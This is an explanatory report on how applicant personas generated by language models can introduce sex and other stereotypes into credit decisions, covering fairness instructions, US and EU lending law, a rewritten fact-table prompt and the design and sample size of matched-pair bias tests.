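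Another possibility is that models can more easily disregard race when the prompt states it. Bowen and colleagues tested their instruction with a form that included the line "Race: Black". When a name or neighbourhood implies race, a model must also discount whatever it associates with that name or place. No lending trial has compared the same instruction with stated and implied race. A hiring study provides some evidence against this as the main explanation, because Karvonen and Marks signalled race through names in both settings and the instructions failed only in the realistic one.

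Context is the only one of these explanations that a trial has tested directly, by adding company details to the same résumés. The stricter selection in that trial accounts for part of the difference. Context also does not explain why the mortgage studies disagree, since both used short forms with no company text. The applications in *Hidden in the Reasons* contained less information than those that Bowen and colleagues used, which included a credit score and the property's value. A model may rely more on group signals when it is given too much irrelevant text or too little relevant information, but no trial of fairness instructions has tested the second possibility.

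Naming the group or signal in the instruction could help by telling the model what to disregard, or hurt by drawing attention to it. The instruction that worked best for GPT-4 Turbo named no group. For Llama 3.1 8B, naming the neighbourhood's demographics coincided with a large improvement, while Hoffstedde and colleagues' instruction, which explicitly mentioned names and gender, had no clear effect. These instructions also differ in many other ways, including length and legal warnings. None of the trials ran the proper test, which would compare two instructions that are identical except that only one names the group.

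The instruction's position may matter too. Bowen and colleagues repeated theirs right before each question, while *Hidden in the Reasons* put its instructions in the system message. Moving the same sentence from one place to the other would be an easy test, but neither study tried it.

### Fairness instructions in a persona prompt

No trial has tested a fairness instruction in a prompt that asks for an applicant persona, so its effect there can only be inferred. The trials in lending and hiring mostly asked for a decision, which a model can make from the figures or work history it has. A persona prompt may ask for the applicant's risk tolerance when the record contains nothing about it. An instruction to be fair adds no information about the applicant, so guessing is still the easiest way to complete the answer.

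An instruction to assume nothing, like the one in MASCA's persona prompt, conflicts with the request more directly. Hoffstedde and colleagues' experiment included a similar conflict. Every prompt included the line "Do not add information that is not explicitly stated", but also required a score for the candidate's fit with Japanese workplace culture, although a work history reveals little about this. The models scored women's names 0.14 points higher than men's. The researchers did not test the prompts without that line, so it may have reduced the gap, but it did not prevent one.

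The credit-history codes in *Hidden in the Reasons* suggest a further risk. Llama 3.1 8B was told to select only reasons that were a meaningful factor in its decision, so it could have left that code out. It still cited a credit history it had never seen, and did so unequally after being told to disregard the neighbourhood. A model writing a persona has less freedom to leave a trait out, because the prompt names the traits to include.

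Fairness instructions could also make a persona's guesses harder to find. A model might respond by becoming vaguer, as Qwen did when it chose "other" more often, and replace "her children's needs leave her finances stretched" with "some uncertainty about her financial position". A reviewer searching for stereotypes would probably miss the second phrase, but the agents that assess the loan could still count it against her.

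Giving the instruction only to those later agents might do even less. An agent told to disregard sex can ignore a field containing "female", but it can't easily tell that "cautious with money" came from the same field. The persona writer would therefore need the instruction too.

Even a fairly successful instruction could leave a substantial effect. In the earlier example with four agents, a stereotype in the persona lowered an applicant's score by 6 points and raised her chance of refusal from 27 to 73 percent. The instruction "use no bias" removed 60 percent of the interest-rate gap for GPT-4 Turbo. If an instruction to the persona writer reduced the applicant's penalty by the same share, the penalty would fall to 2.4 points and her chance of refusal would be 45 percent.

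## Lending law and what is known of lenders' practice

A lender is still legally responsible for any stereotyping that persists after a model is instructed to be fair. US law bars lenders from considering an applicant's sex or race and requires them to give accurate reasons for a refusal. A persona in the prompt makes both duties harder to meet. Little is public about how lenders use language models, so it is unclear how many this affects.

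### Evidence of use by lenders

According to figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons*, 38 percent of lenders used AI in 2024. Of those, 63 percent relied on outside suppliers for tasks such as sorting documents, underwriting and risk scoring. The figures cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show how many lenders used language models or applicant personas.

Neither the adoption figures nor the tests of MASCA establish that any lender generates applicant personas. MASCA is a research prototype that Jajoo and colleagues tested on past loans, and their tests show only that someone can build such a system. A vendor's advertisement would show that a company is selling one, and a pilot would show that a lender has tried it, perhaps without acting on the results. Only evidence from a system in regular use would show that personas affect real borrowers. The adoption figures do not separate these stages.

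Lenders' own audits could show whether they use personas and how often those personas harm applicants, but lenders rarely publish them. US regulators also keep their fair-lending examinations confidential, which lets lenders speak more openly to examiners but prevents outsiders from seeing what lenders do. The lack of a public case would therefore be weak evidence that lenders don't use personas. Lenders' legal duties also can't be used to estimate how often a persona harms an applicant.

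### How US lenders check their models

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is the best account of lenders' practice. It draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every participant who worked for a lender covered by the fair-lending laws said their employer had a unit responsible for compliance. The sample included no small lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their employers too favourably.

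A model review usually begins with a risk rating, and models that approve or price loans get the most scrutiny. Reviewers then ask whether each input variable is a protected characteristic, whether it has a sensible connection with creditworthiness, and how closely it correlates with a protected characteristic. A former regulator said that lenders often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. Green variables have a clear relationship to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and modellers may not use red ones.

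The riskiest models also undergo tests of their outcomes. Lenders compare groups' approval rates, as in the four-fifths rule, or calculate the standardized mean difference between their scores:

(average score of group A − average score of group B) / standard deviation

If men's scores average 10 points above the cut-off and women's average 5 points above it, with a standard deviation of 10, the difference is 0.5 standard deviations. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally don't know applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. They have no comparable method for most other characteristics, and one engineer said that testing mostly covered race and sex.

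One lender compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered a model low-risk if it did not widen the existing differences. A model prompted with a persona could pass this check and still misjudge individuals. If 10 percent of a group's past borrowers had defaulted and the model gave every member a 10 percent risk, its average prediction would match the past rate even though it had not distinguished careful borrowers from reckless ones.

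When lenders find a large disparity, many search for a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most participants described removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. A few described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest among those within 1 or 2 percent of the original's performance. Others accepted almost no loss in performance. Some modellers would reject an alternative that scored 0.49, against the original's 0.50, on a common measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. Executives could also overrule the fair-lending unit and accept the legal risk.

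A persona is an obvious candidate for removal when a lender searches for a less discriminatory alternative. The lender could run past applications through the pipeline with and without it. If removing the persona narrowed the gap between groups and left the predictions equally good, the lender would have found such an alternative. There is little reason to expect a large loss of accuracy, since the persona adds no information about the applicant to the record.

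Some lenders might never run that test. One bank's fair-lending lawyer told Black and colleagues that the bank saw little value in statistical testing when a model's inputs were ordinary credit data or came from the application form. A persona writer also works from the application form, so a lender could skip testing it for the same reason and miss what the model had added.

### Reviewing sentences instead of variables

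These procedures suit a fixed list of variables. A reviewer can examine the 20 fields of the German Credit data once, because "savings" means the same thing for every applicant. But a persona writer can make new claims about each applicant, so a lender with 10,000 applications a year and ten sentences per persona would have 100,000 sentences to check.

Coloured lists also work poorly for text. A lender can put "sex" on the red list and remove the field, but the persona may still mention "a working mother" or "a cautious homemaker". Banning those phrases would not prevent the model from generating others with the same meaning.

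A persona's correlation with sex is also harder to measure. A reviewer can directly calculate how savings differ between men and women, but has to turn personas into numbers first. Counting how often the word "cautious" appears would miss phrases such as "prefers security". Training a second model to guess the applicant's sex from personas without names or pronouns would catch more variations, but the model might guess correctly from a legitimate fact, such as an occupation.

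Removing one trait from the prompt is also less precise than removing a column from a table. If a lender deleted "risk tolerance" from MASCA's persona prompt, the model could put the same guess under "behavioral insights". A supplier's update to the model could change the text even if the lender kept the same prompt.

Free text is easier to check than the internal calculations of a complex scoring model, because people can read it. A reviewer who finds "As a woman, she is likely to avoid risk" has clear evidence of a problem. Outcome tests still work, because they compare decisions and don't require anyone to interpret the persona.

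### What US lenders may consider

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in every aspect of a credit transaction based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age (provided the applicant is old enough to sign a contract). It also protects people who receive income from public assistance and those who have in good faith exercised their rights under the federal consumer credit laws.

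The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B. Its rules on evaluating applications, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, would restrict several fields in the German Credit data if a US lender collected them:

| Field | What Regulation B allows |
|---|---|
| Sex | The lender may not consider it in any aspect of the transaction |
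| Marital status | The lender must judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards, but may check whether a spouse has rights over the collateral |
| Age | The lender may use it only in limited ways |
| Telephone registered in the borrower's name | The lender may not consider the listing, but may consider whether the home has a telephone |
| Foreign worker status | The lender may consider immigration status, but not national origin |

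A US lender using a system like MASCA would therefore have to withhold the combined field for sex and marital status from the persona writer and the assessing agents. It could still use applicants' sex in a separate fairness test.

The rules on age depend on the type of system. A statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age to predict repayment, but it must treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. Any other system is "judgmental". This would probably include a language model that produces a score without a formula or data on past borrowers. A judgmental system may consider age only to evaluate a "pertinent element of creditworthiness", case by case.

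The CFPB gives the example of a young applicant who has been in a job only briefly because they have just started working. MASCA's Employment Stability Index also relates time in a job to age, but it applies the same division to everyone rather than assessing applicants case by case. Calling the system a scoring system would not help the lender either, because the index gives a 62-year-old a lower value than a younger applicant with the same time in the job.

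Lending law also prohibits lenders from assuming that a category of people is likely to have children and lose income as a result. Lenders must judge the reliability of part-time earnings, alimony and pensions from the applicant's own circumstances, not from group statistics. If a model given a persona produced the prediction "Her income may fall if she has another child", the prediction would conflict with the ban on assumptions about childbearing, even if it were accurate on average.

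### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy harms one group more than another without adequate justification. Regulation B covered both for decades. In April 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate impact from the regulation, effective 21 July. Under the new rule, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group.

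The change could matter a great deal for personas. If the persona writer reads "female" and describes the applicant as cautious, but describes an otherwise identical man as comfortable with risk, the system has considered sex, which Regulation B still forbids. The lender might argue that it never intended this, but the ban has no exception for accidental use.

If the writer receives no information about sex but infers caution from a job in childcare, the criterion is neutral on its face. Even if it caused the system to refuse many more women than men, the amended regulation would treat it as discrimination only if the lender had intended that effect. A matched-pair test on sex could detect the first problem but not this one.

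Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in Washington on 27 May. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are scheduled until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing the plaintiffs.

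The main dispute is over whether Congress meant the act to cover disparate impact. The CFPB argues that the act lacks the language about effects that supports disparate-impact claims under other laws, and that earlier regulators relied only on congressional reports. Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently interpreted the act as covering disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the Washington case to reach the Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

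Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and the new rule does not change that. A persona that lowered approvals for one group could therefore expose a lender to a disparate-impact claim over a mortgage, even where Regulation B no longer provides for one over a car loan.

The rule may also reduce testing. Black and colleagues' interviewees said regulators' examinations did more than private lawsuits to make lenders check their models. Even before the rule, the CFPB had said it would not pursue bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence. The interviews took place before the rule was final, so lenders may now test less than the interviewees described.

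Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy home loans from lenders, have introduced mandatory AI governance rules. *Hidden in the Reasons* dates Freddie Mac's rules to December 2025 and Fannie Mae's to April 2026, and says both require mortgage lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. Documentation would make a persona prompt easier to audit, but the model's guesses under that persona could still be inaccurate.

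### "Low risk tolerance" as a reason for refusal

Suppose the woman applying for the car loan would score 52 without a persona, and the cut-off is 50. With a persona that describes her as having "low risk tolerance", she scores 46. The lender refuses the loan and has to explain why.

Regulation B, as quoted in the bankers' forum discussion *Reg B adverse action*, requires a lender to give a specific statement of the principal reasons for an adverse action. The lender can't simply cite its internal standards or a failed score. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". In a judgmental system, they must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the decision-maker reviewed.

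"Low risk tolerance" did affect the decision, but the model inferred it without support from her record. If the lender gives it as the reason, it presents a model's guess as a fact about her. If the lender cites her existing debts instead, the notice is inaccurate, because she would have got the loan with the same debts and no persona. The lender can avoid both problems only by keeping the guess out of the decision.

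The odd wording of a notice that cites risk tolerance is a smaller problem. The CFPB does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and even "age of automobile" can be a valid reason if a scoring system scored it. But an applicant can check the age of her car, whereas she has no document to check her risk tolerance against, and she might reasonably think that caution makes her a safer borrower. The notice would not tell her what to correct before applying again.

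If the model inferred her caution from her sex, the phrase would also hide an unlawful reason, because a compliance officer reading the notice would see no mention of sex. The earlier hiring and mortgage experiments showed that a model's stated reasons can leave out something that influenced its decision or cite information it never received.

The lender also could not call the application incomplete for lacking the trait. It may do so only when it doesn't have enough information to decide and the applicant could supply what is missing. If the rest of the form was sufficient, missing information is not a valid reason for refusal.

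Using a conventional credit score alongside the agents doesn't solve the problem. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and the agents then refuse her, the reasons the lender gives must come from the agents' assessment, even if reasons based on the score would look more respectable.

A 2022 CFPB circular explained that lenders who refuse credit must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and a 2023 circular covered the proper use of sample forms for refusal notices. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Regulation B still imposes the duty to give specific reasons, and the US law firm Mitchell Sandler considered the 2022 guidance nothing new (*Monthly Fintech 5 Newsletter*, 2025).

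Lenders also give vague reasons for refusals without language models. An analysis of US mortgage data from 2018 to 2021, cited in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found that lenders were more likely to give "other" as the reason when they refused applicants of colour than when they refused comparable white applicants. Giving a language model a persona would add another source of reasons that applicants can't check.

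### European rules on credit scoring and profiling

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. High-risk systems will have to meet requirements including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline implementation EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring.

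The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to European lenders since 2018, defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their economic situation, reliability and behaviour. An applicant persona closely fits this definition, so a lender needs a legal basis to create one and must tell applicants how it uses their data.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. These rules are harder to apply to an inference than to a stated fact. An applicant can correct a wrong income with a payslip, but no document proves that she is comfortable with risk, and the lender might defend its description of her as an opinion. If the persona labelled the description as an estimate and listed the entries it was based on, she could at least challenge the reasoning.

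The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Lenders may make these decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires it or the applicant has explicitly consented. Even then, the applicant can ask for a human review and contest the result.

Having an employee review the final score may not be enough to avoid these restrictions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a score based on a persona if the employee usually just accepts it. A reviewer who sees only the persona and the final score would also struggle to notice that the record never mentioned the applicant's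 attitude to risk.

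## Rewriting the persona prompt and testing the result

A lender could have the model list facts rather than write a character description, instead of adding an instruction to be fair. Nobody has published a trial of this change in a credit pipeline, but experiments in other settings support parts of it, and a lender could test the full change on its own past applications.

### From a character sketch to a table of facts

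The prompt below would replace the persona prompt by Jajoo and colleagues, for a loan form with twelve relevant fields:

> Turn the attached loan record into a table for the credit assessors.
>
> 1. Write one row for each field on the attached list, and no other rows.
> 2. In each row, give the field's name, its recorded value and the meaning of that value in the attached codebook.
> 3. If a field is blank, write "not stated". Do not estimate the value or comment on its absence.
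> 4. Leave out any statement about the applicant's character, habits, attitudes, family life or plans, even if it seems likely.
> 5. Copy the ratios and their formulas from the calculator's output. Do not calculate anything yourself.
> 6. Do not rate the applicant or recommend a decision.

The remaining changes are outside the prompt. Ordinary software computes the ratios, using formulas that people have chosen, and counts the completed fields to measure how complete the evidence is. The assessing agents separately judge whether the evidence favours the applicant.

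The software gives each agent only the fields its task requires. The agent that examines past repayment gets the credit history and existing credits, and the agent that examines debts gets the loan terms and other instalment plans. Neither needs sex, marital status or age. If the affordability calculation includes dependants, the software can use their number and pass on only the result. Before any agent reads the table, the software compares every row with the record and rejects rows that don't match or aren't on the list.

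For a short form, software could fill in the whole table without a language model. A model is more useful when the facts are in letters, payslips or bank statements. *Janus* (2026) includes an intake prompt that tells an agent to extract data and return an empty value if the application doesn't clearly state the amount. But the underwriting agent receives the original application along with the extracted data. In a system meant to withhold protected fields, this would let the underwriting agent see them.

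### The invented applicant, before and after

The earlier example was a 31-year-old skilled employee who wanted 3,000 DM for a used car. Suppose she also has two existing credits at the bank and no instalment plans elsewhere, and has left the entry for property blank. Her output would change as follows:

| Original persona | Fact table |
|---|---|
| "She is 31, rents her home and works as a skilled employee." | Housing: rents. Job: skilled employee. |
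| "She wants 3,000 DM over 24 months for a used car." | Amount: 3,000 DM. Duration: 24 months. Purpose: used car. |
| "Repayments will come to at least 125 DM a month." | Calculated: 3,000 / 24 = 125 DM a month before interest |
| "Her years in the job divided by her age come to between 0.03 and 0.13." | Time in job: 1 to 4 years |
| "Her account is overdrawn and she has less than 100 DM in savings." | Checking account: overdrawn. Savings: below 100 DM. |
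| "She tends to spend what she earns and rarely plans ahead." | No row |
| "She has repaid her existing credits on time." | Credit history: existing credits repaid on time so far. Existing credits: 2. |
| "This reflects a responsible attitude to money." | No row |
| "Since her divorce she has been cautious about financial risk." | No row |
| "Family responsibilities may limit her ability to save." | No row |
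| No mention of property or other instalment plans | Property: not stated. Other instalment plans: none. |
| "context_confidence_score: 0.45" | Fields completed: 11 of 12 |

The table would be identical for a man with the same finances. It still contains the overdrawn account, which may count against her, but an assessing agent now has to draw that conclusion itself.

The evidence for the changes varies in strength. In the table below, "direct" means that researchers made the same kind of change and measured its effect, though not in a pipeline with applicant personas.

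| Change | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delete traits that no field supports | The model invents a trait because the format requires one | Direct |
| Allow "not stated" | The model fills a blank with a guess | Direct, but many models ignore the option |
| Tie each fact to a field | Guesses look like facts | Indirect |
| Compute ratios in code | The model makes arithmetic errors or improvises a formula | Direct, with no clear gain for short records |
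| Separate completeness from favourability | A thin file looks like a bad applicant | None |
| Restrict each agent's fields | Sex or age influences an agent that doesn't need it | Direct, with results that vary by model |
| Check every row | False statements reach later agents | Indirect |

### Required answers and invented ones

The best evidence for deleting traits comes from *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026). Usman asked 13 models to describe how people had reacted to something, but gave them material that did not show this, such as a social-media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2 percent of trials when it could answer in prose, and in all 40 trials when it had to complete a form with a required field for public sentiment. Ten of the 13 models invented an answer every time they had to complete the form.

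Usman also tested a conflict like the one in MASCA's prompt by telling six models not to infer sentiment. When the models answered in prose, this instruction cut invented answers from 39 to 4 percent. It made no difference for four of the six when they had to use the required form, although each model had only ten trials.

The type of field also affected whether a model made up an answer. In a second task, the models filled in forms about customers whose phone calls had no transcripts. GPT-5.5 chose a mood from the required menu in all 20 trials, but where the form required a quotation, it never invented one and wrote that none was available. MASCA's persona report is free text, so a model could include a similar disclaimer. The "context_confidence_score" must be a number, so a model can't add a disclaimer there, which is a good reason to remove the field.

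Adding an "insufficient evidence" option worked for GPT-5.5, which always used it, and for Claude Opus 4.8, which used it 91 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented answers in 90 percent of trials, and the nine open models did so in 60 to 100 percent. A lender should therefore delete the row for risk tolerance rather than rely on the model to write "not stated". The option is still necessary for form fields that some applicants leave blank.

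### Facts and ratios from code

In *JevRisk*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that resembles the fact table. Software turns an applicant's credit history into a list of warning signs, each defined, marked present or absent, and supported with evidence such as "5 of 19 instalments paid 5 or more days late". A language model called Jev then estimates the risk from this list and the rest of the application.

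On 4,000 applicants to the consumer lender Home Credit, this system had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.628 for predicting payment difficulties, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.604 when Jev read the raw credit records instead. For applicants with 30 records or fewer, the difference was only 0.005, well within the margin of error. For a lender with a 20-field form, the main benefit of computing ratios in code would therefore be correct arithmetic that an auditor can trace, rather than better predictions.

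The experiment also suggests that generalizations add little. Jev answered a separate question about whether the applicant's occupation in itself made repayment difficulties likely. Multiplying this answer by the main risk estimate raised the AUC from 0.627 to 0.628, and averaging the two raised it to 0.635. A guess about temperament would probably add even less, because occupation is at least a recorded fact. A lender with many past loans could do better than any of these prompts with a logistic regression, which reached an AUC of 0.714 when trained on about 62,000 Home Credit applicants.

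People should choose the formulas because a model that writes the code might choose unsuitable inputs. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) tests prompts in which a model selects the inputs for a credit-risk function from a list that includes age and sex. MASCA's Employment Stability Index shows that a formula written by people can also introduce age, so someone has to review the formulas either way.

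A fact table also removes the applicant's writing style, so agents that read only the table can't react to the applicant's grammar. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model approved a loan application written in flawless English but refused one with the same finances and frequent grammatical errors. It gave the credit score as its reason, although the score was the same in both. One example can't show how often this happens.

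### Withholding fields from an agent

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* tested a compromise between removing a field and telling the model to disregard it. GPT-4.1 read a case that stated the person's race and gender, followed by a copy without them, and was told to judge only the copy. Its answers differed by an average of 7.25 units on a log-odds scale from those it gave when it had never seen those details, compared with 3.85 without that instruction. The loan assessment agent should therefore run as a separate call that never contains the protected fields.

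Software, rather than the model, should remove references to race and gender. When GPT-4.1 was instructed to ignore race and gender and prepared cases for a "blind" copy of itself, 33 percent of the cases still contained gendered pronouns. For the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, it was 78 percent.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, removed names, ages and genders from descriptions of emergency patients. Five models rated how urgently each patient needed care, using 9,346 pairs of descriptions that originally differed in the patient's name and gender. The table shows how often the two ratings in a pair differed.

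| Model | With name, age and gender | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Removing the details may have helped more models than the two that visibly improved. If the removal was complete, the two descriptions in each pair became identical, and any remaining differences were random variation between calls. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation. With the details, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. Without them, the ratio was 1.00, although the two ratings in a pair differed just as often. Young and Matthews measured this variation only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 repeated ratings changed, so the explanation is untested for the other models.

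### Checking the table

A checker has to verify the "not stated" entries as well as the values. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) sorts each claim in a memo into verified, unverified, refuted or not applicable. One refuted claim was that a company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, but the company's filing did disclose it. In a loan table, the same mistake could omit an applicant's savings.

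A model used to check another model's output also makes errors. *EIO-Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation of a credit-underwriting agent in which a jury of models judged 184 claims. In 43 cases, the decision rested only on a quotation that did not appear in any source. Software can catch this by searching the record for the quoted words. *Pramana* (2026) proposes a similar check for underwriting, in which software fetches the source record and compares it with the value the agent reported, but the paper gives only a worked example.

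A person still has to check the rows that require interpretation. A prototype in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) found most of the known exceptions to a lender's policy, but it also raised false alarms and could not replace a full manual review.

### Objections to the rewritten prompt

Withholding protected fields doesn't remove proxies for them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives location as an example, and Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race from attendance at a college such as Morehouse, where most students are Black. The fact table keeps a model from turning such a clue into a written guess about character, but the clue can still affect an agent's assessment. A lender can leave out names and colleges if they add nothing to the prediction, but it can't leave out every field that differs between groups, because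 income is one of them.

Withholding the fields can also make auditing harder. A lender that never records sex can't compare approval rates for men and women. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) notes that such information is often unavailable because of privacy, law and limits on data collection, and warns that names and countries are only proxies for it. Where the law allows a lender to collect the information, the lender can keep it in a separate file for auditors to match with the decisions afterwards. Matched pairs also avoid the problem, since the auditor assigns the group.

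A more serious objection is that agents may count "not stated" against the applicant. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, had five models choose between job candidates who were identical except for their answers to a question about disability. Every model chose candidates who answered "I do not want to answer" less often than those who reported no disability. GPT-4o mini chose them even less often than candidates who reported a disability.

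Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in lending. About 31 percent of Home Credit applicants had no stated occupation, and Jev gave them a median occupational risk of 0.21, compared with 0.14 for the others. The researchers changed the score for a missing occupation to 0.14 so that it counted as a typical job. A lender could do the same or ask the applicant for their occupation. Deleting a trait such as risk tolerance avoids this problem because the row disappears for everyone.

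A narrative might help applicants with short credit histories. Someone who has just moved to the country may have paid rent on time for years, and a missed payment may have followed an illness that is now over. A table limited to standard fields would omit both facts. The lender could add rows for verified rent payments and dated events reported by the applicant, with the source of each. This would keep the useful content of a narrative without asking a model to describe the applicant's character. Researchers have not compared narratives with tables for such applicants.

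A row can cite the right field and still be wrong if the codebook is wrong. The incorrect labels in the German Credit codebook, for example, would pass an automatic comparison with the record. Including definitions makes such errors easier to notice, but someone who knows how the lender collected the data still has to check the codebook.

### A test with four versions

To find out whether the rewritten prompt works, a lender could take past applications with known outcomes and make two copies of each, one labelled male and one female. It would then run both copies through four versions of the pipeline:

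| Version | What the assessing agents receive | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | The record | The gap without a persona |
| Original persona | The record and a persona based on all of it | How much the persona adds to the gap |
| Fact table | The record and the new table | Whether the rewrite removes the added gap |
| Persona without protected fields | The record and a persona whose writer did not see sex, marital status or age | Whether the added gap depends on the writer seeing those fields |

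In this test, the assessing agents see the sex label in all four versions, so that only the description changes. No agent should see the label in real decisions, but hiding it from every agent in the test would make the two copies identical, and the comparison would measure only noise. A fifth version with the same facts in plain prose would show whether any improvement comes from the table format.

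The applications should include many borderline cases, so that approvals can differ. The test should also be able to detect a gap in either direction. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) includes a credit prompt that keeps finances fixed and varies the labels for age, race, sex, citizenship and education. Many auditors would not expect the group named in its title to be rated lowest.

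The lender should run every copy at least three times, starting with a new persona each time. It can then use the majority decision for each copy. For an application that the system approves 90 percent of the time, using the majority of three runs cuts disagreement between identical copies from 18 percent to about 5. The single runs are still worth reporting because a real applicant normally gets only one.

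Besides approvals, the lender should compare interest rates and the reasons for refusals, and count how often the reasons cite information missing from the record. *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes inventions, which are values given where the record has none, from omissions, which are values left out where the record has one. The lender should count both when scoring the table, because a cautious model could reduce inventions simply by writing "not stated" too often.

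Accuracy shows whether a fairer version of the prompt predicts repayment as well as the original, but measuring it can't replace comparing matched pairs. In the emergency-care test, DeepSeek's ratings agreed with hospital admissions about equally well for women and men, even though it was biased against women.

### Swapping only the persona

Comparing versions shows how much a persona adds to a gap, but not how much the sex label and the persona each contribute within one version. To separate them, a lender can keep the record fixed and swap its persona for the one written for the other copy. Morla and colleagues define the same kind of replay, which changes only the group signal entering one component, but they have not measured individual components this way.

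The swap creates four combinations. These approval rates are invented:

| | Persona written for the male copy | Persona written for the female copy |
|---|---|---|
| Record labelled male | 62% | 58% |
| Record labelled female | 61% | 57% |

The total gap is 62 − 57 = 5 percentage points. Changing only the persona moves the approval rate by 4 points in either row, and changing only the label moves it by 1 point in either column. The persona therefore accounts for four fifths of this gap. If the persona's effect differed between the two rows, it would depend on the label, and the lender should report both figures.

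The personas must refer to "the applicant" instead of using names or pronouns. Otherwise the swapped text will contradict the record, which might change decisions by itself. In the emergency-care test, Gemini changed its rating in 19.2 percent of cases when only the patient's gender changed and in 11.7 percent when the name also changed to match. But replacing a name with another of the same gender had nearly as large an effect (18.5 percent), so contradiction can't be the whole explanation.

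The swap also needs a control, because two personas written from the same record will differ. The lender can write a second persona for the female copy, use it in place of the first, and count how many decisions change. The original swap shows a group effect only if it moves decisions consistently in one direction, which the control should not do.

### How many applications the test needs

The number of pairs depends on how often decisions change and how strongly the changes lean one way. Let p be the share of pairs in which only the female copy is refused, and q the share in which only the male copy is refused. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, McNemar's test needs about

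n = [1.96 × √(p + q) + 0.84 × √(p + q − (p − q)²)]² / (p − q)²

pairs. If 5 percent of decisions change against women and 2 percent in their favour, this gives

n = [0.519 + 0.221]² / 0.03² ≈ 610

With 610 pairs, the lender could expect about 31 changes against women and 12 in their favour, a split with a p-value of about 0.005. The exact form of the test is slightly stricter and would need around 660 pairs. With only 115 records, as in MASCA's gender test, the lender would detect a difference of this size less than a quarter of the time.

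| Changes against women | Changes in their favour | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 220 |
| 5% | 2% | 610 |
| 10% | 7% | 1,480 |
| 3% | 2% | 3,920 |

The second and third rows have the same gap of 3 percentage points, but the third has more changes in both directions, as would happen with a noisier model. These extra changes more than double the number of pairs needed, which is another reason to use majority decisions.

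Showing that one version is fairer than another takes a larger sample. If the gap is significant with the original persona but not with the fact table, that doesn't prove the table helped, because the two gaps might be nearly the same size. The lender has to compare the gaps application by application. If the original persona changes 5 percent of decisions in one direction and 2 percent in the other, the fact table changes 2 percent in each direction, and the two sets of changes are independent, the comparison needs about 950 applications.

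A test of numerical scores can detect a difference with far fewer applications than a test of approvals. In simulations by Morla and colleagues, 36 applications with three runs each gave a 97 percent chance of detecting a shift in one group's scores equal to half the standard deviation of the noise. A lender could therefore start with scores and interest rates. It would still need the larger test of approvals, because a shift in scores does not show how many people would lose a loan.

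The main test would take 22,800 runs of the pipeline (950 applications × two copies × four versions × three repeats). The persona swap would add 5,700 runs for its two mixed combinations, plus the control runs, but these could reuse personas from the main test. The lender should choose its main comparison before looking at the results, because with four versions and several outcomes, some differences will look significant by chance.
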